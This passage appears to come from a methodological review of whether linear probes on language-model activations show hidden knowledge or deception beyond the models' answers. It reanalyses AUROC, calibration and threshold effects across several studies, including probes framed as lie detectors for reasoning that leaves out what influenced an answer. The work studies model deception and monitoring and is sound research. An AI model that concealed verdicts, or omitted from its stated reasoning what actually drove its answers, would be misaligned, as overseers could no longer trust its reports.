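The 8B model's free replies were less accurate than the 4B model's because some didn't follow the required format, not because of a misplaced threshold. In 113 of the 1,200 replies, the 8B model wrote neither YES nor NO, and the team counted these as wrong. Comparing the YES and NO logits directly avoids this problem. So a probe can also be more accurate than a model's answers because the model didn't follow the format instructions.

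The remaining lead in AUROC is small at 4B and 8B, but the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, though only just at 8B. The practical gain is also modest. The probe got 52 (63.4%) of the 4B model's 82 wrong items right, but its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, so it also got about 30 items wrong that the model had right.

A single prompt might have an unusual offset, so Villuri and colleagues varied the prompt for five models from three families. They used three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 combinations of model and prompt. Across the 90 combinations whose labels were meaningful words, the rank correlation between the size of the offset and accuracy was −0.93. This result is stronger because, for most models, the prompts changed the ranking less than the offset. Phi-3.5-mini's AUROC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968. Fitting one threshold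 per prompt cut the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across prompts from 0.107 to 0.022. SmolLM2-1.7B's AUROC, however, ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 across prompts, about as widely as its accuracy.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found much the same when models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Reversing the order of the two answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and the sensitivity by only 0.16.

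The evidence here suggests that training models to please human raters does not cause the bias towards YES. The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before any such training, and the 4B model had almost none.

### Telling a bad threshold from a concealed verdict

Villuri and colleagues measure the AUROC of the margin and of a probe to distinguish three possible explanations for why a model's answers carry no information about truth.

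| Explanation | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated: the threshold is misplaced | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed: the verdict does not reach the margin | About 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
| Absent: there is no verdict to find | Low | About as low | Nothing |

"Concealed" here means only that a linear probe can find information that the final layer's comparison of YES and NO does not use, and it implies no intent. Real cases can involve both miscalibration and concealment. Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task is mostly miscalibrated, but the probe's extra 0.076 shows some concealment.

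A method for finding hidden verdicts should be able to detect when there are none. The team tested this with a maze task in which an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The candidate conclusion states the ant's final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so the candidate alone doesn't reveal whether it is true, and a probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500.

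Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe had 0.581, which the team classes as absence. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had 0.587 and the probe 0.704. As expected, the probe detected less when the task was too hard for the model than when the model could partly solve it. Absence here is relative to linear probes, and a more flexible classifier might have found something on the long paths. The short paths are also a better example of concealment than anything in the logic task, because the probe's lead of 0.118 over the margin is larger than the margin's lead over chance. The team's summary range for the concealed part of the gap, 0.008 to 0.076, excludes this case.

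### Rankings that run backwards

The other 30 combinations of model and prompt used arbitrary symbols as labels, and a misplaced threshold did not explain the errors there. In one prompt, Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they did not. With one order of the options, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.03, meaning that nearly every invalid conclusion scored higher than nearly every valid one. Adding a bias cannot change the order of the scores, so accuracy stayed at about 50% after correction. Reversing the scores would have fixed the ranking almost completely, so the model apparently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but matched them to the wrong letters.

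Laubrock also found backward rankings with ordinary True/False answers, and therefore objects to treating the threshold as the general explanation. The clearest case uses publicly available negated statements about which country a city is in. The base version of Apertus 1.5 8B answered "False" almost every time, which at first looks like Qwen3-0.6B with the bias reversed, but its sensitivity was −0.88 (an AUROC of about 0.27). A probe on the last token of the prompt nevertheless separated true from false statements perfectly. Another base model, OLMo 2 7B, also nearly always answered "False" but had an AUROC of about 0.71, and a probe again separated the statements perfectly. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, Apertus ranked the statements perfectly and OLMo 2 almost perfectly.

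A possible reason is that the base models' answers ignored the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models, the probe ranked the negated statements backwards, as if it registered only whether the city and the country belong together. Laubrock didn't test whether the answers followed that probe item by item. Whatever the reason, these models' activations contained information about truth that no threshold could have brought out in their answers. When a model always gives the same answer, there is reason to suspect the threshold, but the AUROC of the margin is needed to confirm it.

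### Checking a claim that reports only accuracy

Some studies do not report that AUROC. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 80 causal questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, while the models themselves gave that answer 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but fail to express it.

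They reject the idea that the low accuracy reflects an imbalance in the answers, since YES is correct for 47.5% of the questions. But that doesn't rule out a bias towards YES in the models themselves. Two of the nine models they tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, answered YES to all 80 questions and scored exactly 47.5%. Two others, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-7B, answered YES more than 90% of the time. The accuracies of the two that always answered YES are compatible with anything from a useless ranking to a perfect one. The other two each answered NO to two questions where YES was correct and YES to about 40 where it wasn't. That rules out a perfect ranking, but their AUROCs could still be as high as 0.95.

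A misplaced threshold is a poor explanation for some of the other models. Qwen2.5-7B answered YES to 70% of the questions and was right on half of them, so it said YES to 71% of the questions where YES was correct and 69% of those where it wasn't. A good ranking would be unlikely to produce such similar rates at a threshold well inside the range of scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B did worse than chance with a fairly even mix of YES and NO answers, which suggests its ranking is wrong in places. So the claim may well be right for part of the sample. Ding and Zhang say they have released each model's YES and NO probabilities, which anyone could use to compute the missing AUROCs.

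### Written answers and natural tasks

The logic task restricts the model to one word, so the reply has no other features for a probe to use. Most earlier claims about hidden knowledge come from models that write free answers. Villuri and colleagues also had their models write the conclusions themselves, and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. A classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, did as well as the probes or better. For the 4B model, under the strict definition of a correct answer, the classifier's AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often went wrong by writing fragments or half a conclusion, and these errors are visible in the text.

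Poor labels made the problem worse. Keyword matching marked 15.7% of answers as correct, while two stronger language models, used as judges, accepted only 5.5% under the strict definition. Keyword matches depend partly on an answer's wording, so a probe can predict them from the wording without detecting whether the answer is right. An experiment of this kind can't show that the activations hold more information than the text, though the results don't rule this out.

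The team infers from these results that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This is well supported for their own logic task but goes too far as a claim about earlier work. For example, an offset does not change how the output ranks the answers to a question, so it cannot explain the lead that Gekhman and colleagues found. The results are also limited to synthetic logic and maze tasks in English, and to models with at most 8 billion parameters.

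Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested models on more natural material. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved maths problems from two standard sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and then judged whether their own solutions were correct. The table gives the AUROC of the YES/NO verdict, the probability behind it, and a small neural network trained on the models' activations.

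| Model and problems | Verdict | Probability of YES | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 |

In every row, using the probability instead of the verdict closes a large part of the gap, up to 0.29. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, it closes the whole gap. But for Llama on MATH, the probe still beats the probability by 0.169, far more than the 0.008 that Villuri and colleagues found at 8B. The threshold therefore explains a large part of the gap on natural tasks too, but only about half of it for some models.

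The probes had an advantage over the models because they were trained on about 7,000 labelled solutions to the same kind of problem. When Gulati and Wunder trained the probes on one problem set and tested them on the other, the probes did worse than the probability of YES in five of six cases, although numerical precision and the limit on solution length also changed between the sets. For Llama on MATH, a detector that used only shallow features of the text reached 0.780, well above the model's own 0.696. A trained classifier could therefore achieve about half of the probe's remaining lead there without access to the activations.

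## The 2023 study that credited the probes' advantage to calibration

When Burns and colleagues moved the models' cut-off in 2022 to make their comparison fair, about half of their method's lead disappeared. A year later, *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Liu and colleagues, credited calibration with much of probes' advantage over models' own answers. The paper makes a good case that the models were not lying, but a weaker one that calibration explains why the probes did better.

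### The experiment

The team tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on three datasets. Both models were trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, such as "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?", with Wikipedia passages that answer them. *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) introduced SciQ, a dataset of 13,679 science questions written by paid crowd workers. Each question has one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. *CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contains about 13,000 true and false claims that mix facts with common sense, such as the claim that Harry Potter can teach classes on flying a broomstick.

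For each item, the team read the model's answer from its output probabilities. They also trained a linear probe on the model's last layer, using labelled statements or question-answer pairs. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' answers. For GPT-J, the probe's accuracy was 88.6% on SciQ and 71.0% on CREAK, compared with 84.1% and 50.4% for the model's answers. The probe on GPT2-XL reached 63.5% on CREAK.

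To find out where the extra correct answers came from, the team plotted every item in a square. One axis is the probability that the model's output gives to the correct answer, and the other is the probability that the probe gives to it. They named the regions of the square:

- Agreement lies along the diagonal, where the two probabilities are similar.
- "Deception" is the corner where the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. Whether the word fits is a separate matter.
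- Confabulation, by the model or by the probe, covers disagreements in which one of them is uncertain.
- Heterogeneity also involves some uncertainty. The paper associates it with outputs and probes doing better on different subsets of the items.

The "deception" corner wasn't crowded, though it should have been if the models were hiding answers that the probes could read. In a talk on the paper, Stephen Casper, who wrote it with Liu and others, said that most disagreements involved uncertainty on at least one side and that the points lay fairly symmetrically about the diagonal. The team also drew reliability diagrams, which showed that the probes were better calibrated.

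The paper claims that in many cases probes do better because they are better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they get more answers both right and confident. This leaves room for exceptions, and the abstract adds that outputs and probes sometimes succeed on different items.

### Why the plot cannot identify the cause

The symmetry Casper described is decent evidence against lying, because a model that regularly lied would produce many points in the "deception" corner and few in the opposite one. But the symmetry can't be complete, because on CREAK the claims that only GPT-J's probe classified correctly must outnumber those that only its output classified correctly by 20.6% of the dataset. The plot suggests that this surplus consists mostly of uncertain cases.

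But an uncertain disagreement can reflect a difference in discrimination rather than calibration. Suppose there are 100 questions with two candidate answers each. On 80 of them, the output and the probe both give the correct answer a probability of 0.60. On the other 20, the output gives it 0.45 and the probe gives it 0.55. The probe gets all 100 right and the output gets 80. Neither gives any answer a probability above 0.60, so the "deception" corner is empty, yet the probe's whole lead is discrimination, because it ranks the correct answer first on 20 more questions.

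Many statements can also land in the "deception" corner when the output and the probe discriminate equally well. In a dataset of 50 true and 50 false statements, the output might give each true statement a 0.99 probability of being true and each false one 0.90, while the probe gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The output is then confidently wrong about every false statement while the probe is confidently right, which puts half the dataset in that corner. Both still rank every true statement above every false one, so the probe's 50-point lead in accuracy comes entirely from calibration.

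The plot therefore shows how confident the probes and the models' outputs are when they disagree, but not why they disagree. Explaining the disagreement would require comparing their rankings, and Liu and colleagues give no AUROC or resolution for the models' outputs.

The thesis that preceded the paper has the same ambiguity. In *Truthfulness in Large Language Models*, Liu (2023) found that a linear probe on the last layer improves accuracy by reducing the model's confidence in incorrect answers. The probe is only recalibrating if it lowers its confidence in every answer with a given output score, but it is discriminating if it lowers its confidence in just the incorrect ones.

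### SciQ: a gap that no cut-off can explain

The paper reports only accuracy, but its figures are better evidence about ranking than they seem, because the three tasks work differently. The arguments below are not in the paper. A useful first step is to compare GPT-J's accuracy with that of a model that gives the same answer every time or, on SciQ, picks at random.

| Dataset | GPT-J's answers | Constant or random answer |
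|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 50% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 50.4% |

GPT-J's answers beat this baseline only on SciQ. There, each question comes with a right and a wrong answer, and the one that scores higher is picked. If the model generally accepts answers too readily, both scores rise by the same amount, so the pick doesn't change.

With one pair per question, accuracy on SciQ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Gekhman and colleagues later used the same within-question measure to define hidden knowledge. GPT-J's output ranks 84.1% of the pairs correctly, and its probe ranks 88.6% correctly. The probe may also be better calibrated, but calibration cannot explain its higher accuracy here.

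The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. SciQ's standard test set has 1,000 questions, so a lead of 4.5 points is at least 2.7 standard errors. That minimum is for the worst case, where the output and the probe never fail on the same question.

A ranking gap doesn't yet show hidden knowledge, though. Comparing two answers cancels only a bias that affects both equally, and language models also favour some answers because of their wording. One SciQ question asks which type of organism people commonly use to make cheese and yogurt. The correct answer is "mesophilic organisms", and "viruses" is one of the wrong ones. A model could give "viruses" a higher probability just because the word is shorter and far more common, much as OPT-6.7B preferred the flat Earth. Favouring familiar wording can also help a model choose correctly. Another question asks what makes global winds blow at an angle,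 and a model can easily reject "muon effect" because hardly anyone has ever written it.

A probe trained on labelled answers can learn to discount how common a phrase is. A researcher could try to do the same for the output by measuring each answer's probability without the question and subtracting the logarithm of that probability from the answer's score. This correction differs from answer to answer, so it changes the ranking, and it doesn't use the activations. If it closed the 4.5-point gap on SciQ, the probe's lead there would come from a poor choice of output score. If the gap remained, there would be a stronger case that the activations contain information the output doesn't express.

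### CREAK: answers at chance

On CREAK, the reader judges one claim at a time, so a misplaced cut-off can lower accuracy as much as it did for Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-J's score looks very much like the result of a misplaced cut-off. Of the 1,371 claims in CREAK's development set, 691 are true, so a model that always answered "true" would score 50.4%, exactly GPT-J's accuracy. A model that guessed at random would score 50.4% only about once in 50 tries.

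Even if GPT-J gave the same answer to every claim, the disagreements could still be uncertain. If it gave every claim a probability of around 0.6, its output would be wrong about every false claim but not confidently wrong about any of them.

Even if GPT-J did answer "true" every time, its margins could still rank the claims well, badly or not at all. The bell-curve formula from the discussion of thresholds gives rough estimates of how much calibration would explain in each case. If the margins had an AUROC of about 0.78, a better cut-off alone would raise GPT-J's accuracy to the probe's 71%, and calibration would explain the whole gap. At an AUROC of 0.65 it would explain about half, and at 0.5 none. The paper's explanation is therefore possible on CREAK, but calibration may also explain none of the gap.

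The probe's 71% also needs a baseline. Onoe and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 10,000 CREAK claims, using only weighted word counts, and it reached 60.2% on the development set. It could rely on the crowd workers' word choices, since they used "and", "many" and "several" more often in true claims and "not" and "only" more often in false ones. A trained classifier with no access to GPT-J can thus close nearly half the gap in accuracy between GPT-J's answers and its probe. The probe on GPT2-XL, at 63.5%, is only 3.3 points more accurate than the word-count classifier.

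CREAK includes a small test set built from 100 claims, which Onoe and colleagues edited as lightly as possible to make a true and a false version of each. The word counter got only 52% on these. Ranking the two versions of each claim would remove any constant bias, as on SciQ, and most of what can be learned from word counts.

### BoolQ: the majority class in disguise

The outputs of GPT2-XL and GPT-J both scored 61.8% on BoolQ. Two models of such different sizes are unlikely to understand the passages equally well, and a simpler explanation is that both answered "yes" to nearly every question. The correct answer is "yes" for 62.17% of the 3,270 questions in BoolQ's development set, so always answering "yes" would get about 12 more questions right than either model did.

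The models could have scored 61.8% without nearly always answering "yes". If their answers had nothing to do with the truth, they would have had to say "yes" more than 98% of the time to reach that score. But a model that said "yes" to 75% of the questions where "yes" is correct, and to 60% of those where it isn't, would get the same score while having some ability to tell them apart, with an AUROC of about 0.62.

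Moving the cut-off would improve the accuracy of such a model only slightly. Because so many answers in the dataset are "yes", its accuracy could reach at most about 63%, barely better than always answering "yes". Accuracy on BoolQ is therefore a poor way to detect weak information in an output, and a small improvement after recalibration would not show that the output contained no information.

The constant answer is also too low a baseline for the probes on this dataset. Clark and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on BoolQ and found that it reached 64.5% accuracy when given only the questions and 66.7% when given only the passages. They suggest that passages presenting plain facts, like the openings of Wikipedia articles, tend to have the answer "yes". A probe on BoolQ can pick up the same pattern, which would raise its accuracy even if the model hadn't worked out the answer.

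### The ensemble and the fine-tuned model

Liu and colleagues also took a weighted average of the output's probability and the probe's. On SciQ with GPT-J, this ensemble reached 90.5%, 1.9 points better than the probe alone. An average of two probabilities can favour the correct answer only if at least one of them does, so for at least 19 of every 1,000 questions, the output must have ranked the answers correctly when the probe did not.

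Adding the output to the probe helps because each contains some information that the other lacks. If the output were just a degraded copy of what the probe reads, adding it would not help. The difference may arise partly because the probe evaluates a question and answer that the model has already processed, while an output score can measure how strongly the model expected the answer. Casper described the two as different prediction pathways.

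A less interesting explanation for the ensemble's gain is that averaging two imperfect measurements of the same thing tends to cancel some of their errors. A probe fitted to a limited number of examples has somewhat arbitrary weights, and the output's errors have other causes. The ensemble shows that the two scores complement each other, but it doesn't show that the model stores two separate bodies of knowledge. Under either explanation, recalibrating the probe or the output alone could not have produced the gain.

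In their other experiment, the team trained a model on labelled examples from the dataset, as they had trained the probe. They fine-tuned the model's own weights on these examples and then read its answers as before. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK.

Casper thinks the whole pattern arises because labelled examples make the probe better calibrated, and that the probe's advantage disappears once the model gets them too. He adds that unpublished experiments with a contrast-consistency objective, which doesn't need labels, gave similar results.

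The experiment shows that these models can express a better verdict in their answers once they have been taught the task. But it doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. Fine-tuning can change how the model processes a statement, so it can improve the ranking as well as the cut-off. SciQ has no cut-off to improve, so fine-tuning must have improved the ranking there.

The baseline results on CREAK's leaderboard suggest how much a model can learn this way. When Onoe and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa Large, which has 355 million parameters, it reached 80.6%, well above the 71.0% of the probe on the much larger GPT-J. Fine-tuning therefore gives the model more help than is needed to test the calibration hypothesis. That test should use the labels to fit only one number, the cut-off, and leave the model unchanged.

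### A reanalysis that would settle the question

The models, the datasets and the team's code are all public, so the missing measurements would be cheap to make. A researcher would save the output's margin and the probe's score for every item, and then:

1. Compute the AUROC of the margins and of the probe on BoolQ and CREAK, with a paired bootstrap for the difference.
2. Fit a new cut-off for the margins on one part of the data and apply it to the rest. The accuracy this recovers is the part of the probe's lead due to the threshold.
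3. Split each reader's Brier score into miscalibration and discrimination, which would give the reliability diagrams a number to go with them.
4. On SciQ, correct the output for how common each answer is and see whether the probe still ranks more pairs correctly.
5. Train a classifier on the words alone, using the same examples as the probe, to see how much of any remaining lead needs the activations.

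Calibration would explain the probes' advantage on BoolQ and CREAK if the margin and the probe had nearly equal AUROCs and the new cut-off closed the gap. If the margin's AUROC were close to 0.5 and the probe's much higher, the results would instead fit what Villuri and colleagues call concealment. The accuracies on SciQ already rule out a constant bias there.

### Later tests on GPT-J and newer models

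Nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer models with the same datasets and categories. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ran the nearest later test in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They compared outputs with last-layer probes for 15 models, including GPT-J, on five datasets, including BoolQ, and measured ranking.

For each model and dataset, they took the half of the items on which the output's probability of YES was furthest from 0.5. These are the items on which a confident model might be "deceptive" in Liu and colleagues' sense. They then subtracted the output's AUROC on those items from the probe's. For GPT-J on BoolQ, the probe led by 0.21 when it used logistic regression and by 0.14 when it used the difference between the average activations of true and false claims.

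These leads in AUROC are evidence that calibration does not fully explain the probes' advantage for one of the original models on one of the original datasets. GPT-J's output did even worse on a set of short factual statements, where the logistic probe led by 0.54. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the output scored at most 0.46, which is slightly worse than guessing.

However, the choice of items may exaggerate these leads. If a model leans heavily towards YES, all its probabilities are above 0.5, and the "confident" half is the half with the highest scores. Dropping the lower half removes much of the variation in the output that could help rank the items, and probably hurts the probe less. An AUROC over all the items would avoid this problem.

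For newer models, the probes' lead over the output depends on the model. The median lead on BoolQ was 0.021 for the simpler probe and 0.116 for logistic regression. With Llama-70B, the two probes differed from the output by −0.01 and 0.02, so there was almost no advantage to explain, but with Qwen3-27B they led by 0.25 and 0.31.

Gorbett and colleagues also give a rough measure of how much the cut-off matters across all 15 models, by counting how often two models both accept the same false claim. With each output at its own cut-off, this happened for 30.2% of false claims. When they moved the cut-offs so that each output said YES as often as the simpler probe on the same model, the rate fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The cut-off therefore accounted for about four fifths of the difference between outputs and probes. However, any method accepts fewer false claims if it says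 YES less often, and this count leaves out the true claims that the method then rejects.

Calibration does seem to explain the probe's entire advantage in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.756 and the model's written confidence had 0.758.

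## Comparing probes with recalibrated model outputs

When a probe and a model's output have the same AUROC, as they did in that forecasting study, step 2 of the argument from accuracy to lying is doubtful. When the probe's AUROC is higher, step 2 holds. Step 3 is the claim that the model's internal state contains information about truth that its output doesn't express. A higher AUROC is not enough to establish this, because the probe has usually been trained on labelled examples, while the model has usually answered without any.

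### What labels teach a probe

With labels, a probe can set its cut-off correctly and learn which features of a statement correlate with truth in that dataset. Recalibrating the model's output corrects a misplaced cut-off but can't learn those correlations, because Platt scaling fits only two numbers, while a linear probe fits thousands.

Suppose a test set has 50 true and 50 false statements on each of two topics, with these logit margins:

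| Topic | Margin of true statements | Margin of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 5 | 3 |
| Metals | 1 | −1 |

The margin ranks the statements on each topic perfectly. But false statements about rivers outscore true ones about metals, so the AUROC over all 200 statements is only 0.75, and Platt scaling doesn't change it. A probe that reads both the margin and the topic from the activations can learn from labels to subtract 4 from the margin of every statement about rivers, which raises the AUROC to 1. The probe discriminates better, but it adds no information about rivers or metals beyond what the margin already showed. A classifier could make the same correction from the margin and the words of the statement.

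A fair test of step 3 therefore has to match the two readers:

1. Fit the probe and the output's recalibration on the same labelled items, and test both on the same new items, with all answers to a question on one side of the split.
2. Compare AUROC or DSC instead of accuracy or ECE, with a paired confidence interval for the difference.
3. Train another classifier on the same labels, using the text and the output probabilities but no activations, and check whether the activations still add anything.

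Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is unequal, since only the probes are trained on labels. They argue that supervising the output wouldn't help, because the probability of YES is a single number, so recalibrating it only moves the threshold, and a classifier with richer output features would be "a probe in all but name". They are right about recalibration, but a classifier that uses only text and output probabilities doesn't need the model's internal activations, as a probe does. If it does as well as the probe, the information was available without access to those activations.

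### The calibrated baseline of 2022

Burns and colleagues partly met this standard in the study that introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Their "calibrated zero-shot" baseline uses the shifted cut-off described earlier, which makes half the model's answers positive. They had also balanced every dataset so that half the correct answers were positive. The baseline therefore uses the base rate but no individual labels, which makes it a suitable comparison for CCS, which doesn't use individual labels either.

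The search beat this baseline by 4.0 points on average, but the lead varied widely between models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Output | Calibrated output | Search | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
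| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The average leaves out T0. T5 contributes most of the gain among the other five models, and without it the search's lead drops to 1.9 points. The scoring also slightly favoured the search. The search sorts answers into two groups without determining which group means "yes", and the team counted whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. Under that rule, random guessing on 400 items would average about 52%.

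The supervised probe, a logistic regression with about 600 labelled examples for most datasets, beat the calibrated output by 16.5 points on average. The search, which used the same activations without labels, beat it by only 4.0 points. Most of the supervised probe's lead therefore depended on having labels, but the 12.5-point difference isn't necessarily due to information the probe learned from them, because the search may have missed a truth direction already present in the activations.

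T0's developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test items. That is a good reason to leave it out of the average, but it also makes T0 the only model in the table whose outputs were trained on much the same labels as the supervised probe. On T0, the model's output and the probe both score 90.5%, so the probe's lead disappears. The overlap with the test items may have inflated both figures, but the result agrees with the 2023 fine-tuning experiment, in which GPT-J's answers outperformed the probe once the model had also been trained on labelled examples.

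### A forecaster and its probe

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers trained by reinforcement learning to predict real events. The model reads news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with an estimated probability that it is right. The researchers trained the probes on forecasts for the same large set of questions that the forecaster had learned from, then tested them on ten forecasts for each of 302 new questions.

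The probe and the stated confidence tied on AUROC, at about 0.76, and differed only in the probabilities they assigned. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Higher stated confidence still went with higher accuracy, so isotonic regression on the probe's training labels could probably remove most of these errors. The team did not recalibrate the stated confidence in this test, so the comparison of ECEs, 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence, is between a method fitted to labels and one that was not. Another type of probe in the study ranked forecasts well but was persistently overconfident, so reading activations does not guarantee good calibration.

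Much of what the probes detect seems to be question difficulty. Probes that used only the prompt, before the model had reasoned or answered, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten forecasts for a question share one prompt, so these probes can't distinguish a right forecast from a wrong one on the same question. They may have detected whether the articles contained the answer. The model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles contained it and 26–33% of the time when they didn't.

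The team then ran the test on two general-purpose models that it had not trained for forecasting, using 11,835 labelled forecasts per probe.

| Measurement | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probe | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.669 | 0.691 |
| ECE, probe | 0.054 | 0.102 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.287 | 0.255 |
| Probe's lead in AUROC after leakage control | 0.055 | 0.110 |
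| 95% interval for that lead | −0.006 to 0.111 | 0.069 to 0.149 |

The leakage control excludes forecasts where the model wrote its answer while reasoning, because the probe reads activations from that reasoning. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer this way, and only 423 of the 2,960 test forecasts had both no draft and a usable stated confidence. The interval for the probe's lead on those forecasts includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the probe ranks better on this model, but the sample is too small to establish a tie either. For GLM-4.5-Air, the team removed forecasts that stated a probability in the middle of the reasoning, which left 1,747. The probe clearly ranks those forecasts better than the stated confidence does, and recalibrating the stated confidence without changing its order couldn't close the gap.

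That establishes step 2 for GLM-4.5-Air, but not yet step 3. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the probe's lead, but the comparison doesn't include a trained text classifier or token probabilities. Written confidence is also a crude measure of the output if the model keeps giving the same few round numbers, because forecasts with equal confidence can't be ranked against each other.

### Mathematics problems unlike the training set

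The same paper reports a stricter comparison on mathematics, where the output scores include token probabilities and recalibrated confidence. The team trained probes on solutions to 3,999 problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on 580 solutions to 145 problems from two American competitions, AMC and AIME. The probes used the activations just before the final answer.

For ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for the best output score, which came from the token probabilities of the whole solution. The team also tested the model after training it with a published recipe for improving both its answers and its stated confidence. The probe still ranked the solutions better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865, and the interval for the difference ran from 0.023 to 0.109. But the stated confidence had the lower ECE after isotonic regression, 0.125 against the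 probe's 0.143, so the two metrics favored different methods.

Training the model cut the probe's lead in AUROC from 0.143 to 0.064. This fits the pattern in T0 and the forecaster, although the team also prompted the trained model differently. The remaining lead could partly come from recognising hard problems, since the AUROC pools AIME problems with AMC problems, which are generally easier.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also recalibrated both probes and outputs, applying Platt scaling to its probes and to four output-based confidence scores. The output scores then had ECEs between 0.016 and 0.037, generally lower than the probes' ECEs. A linear probe kept the best Brier score, which suggests that it still discriminated better.

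### A "lie detector" for written reasoning

The forecasting team also describes its probes as lie detectors. It removed a news article from the prompt, or added a misleading one, and measured how much each change moved the model's stated probability and the probe's score. Removing an article shifted the stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of these the written reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary sampling variation. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

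This makes the probe useful for checking whether the reasoning leaves something out. But it is weak evidence for step 3, because the team found the 107 cases by looking for changes in the stated probability. The article's influence was already visible in the model's output, even though the model didn't mention the article in its reasoning.

### Making outputs and probes say YES equally often

Gorbett and colleagues took a different route to recalibration, moving each output's cut-off until it said YES as often as the probe on the same model. As noted earlier, two models' outputs then both accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for the simpler of their two probes. The remaining difference is a difference in discrimination. If a share ȳ of the claims is true, then

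share accepted = ȳ × true positive rate + (1 − ȳ) × false positive rate.

When two methods accept the same share of claims, the one with the lower false positive rate must have the higher true positive rate. A probe therefore can't do better in this comparison just by having a stricter threshold for YES.

With logistic regression as the probe, the rates were 14.5% for outputs and 8.8% for probes. The intervals for both differences exclude zero. Gorbett and colleagues found that almost all of the improvement came from each probe being more accurate, and that the probes' mistakes did not overlap less from model to model.

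The probes' lead depends heavily on the dataset. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the simpler probes cut the shared error rate from 21.0% to 10.2%. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one passage implies another, they cut it from 20.7% to 12.9%. There was no clear difference on short factual statements, and the simpler probes did slightly worse than the outputs on BoolQ.

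The probes' leads in AUROC also vary by dataset. On TruthfulQA, the median lead across 15 models was 0.18 for the simpler probe and 0.30 for logistic regression. The medians were 0.008 and 0.073 on IMDB film reviews, and 0.051 and 0.019 on RTE. These leads were measured on the half of the items where the output was most confident, a choice that can exaggerate them, as noted earlier.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest that probes help where models are often confidently wrong, as on TruthfulQA, where 39% of confident answers were wrong. The other datasets fit this explanation less well. Confident answers were wrong 26% of the time on RTE and only 12% on the short factual statements, yet the logistic probe's median lead was much larger on the factual statements, at 0.13. RTE has only 277 items, half of them used for training, so its probes may have had too few labels.

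The models' training seems to matter as well. The study includes three of the models in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the logistic probe's lead in AUROC on the confident half of each dataset.

| Model | Version | TruthfulQA | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Base | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
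| Llama-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
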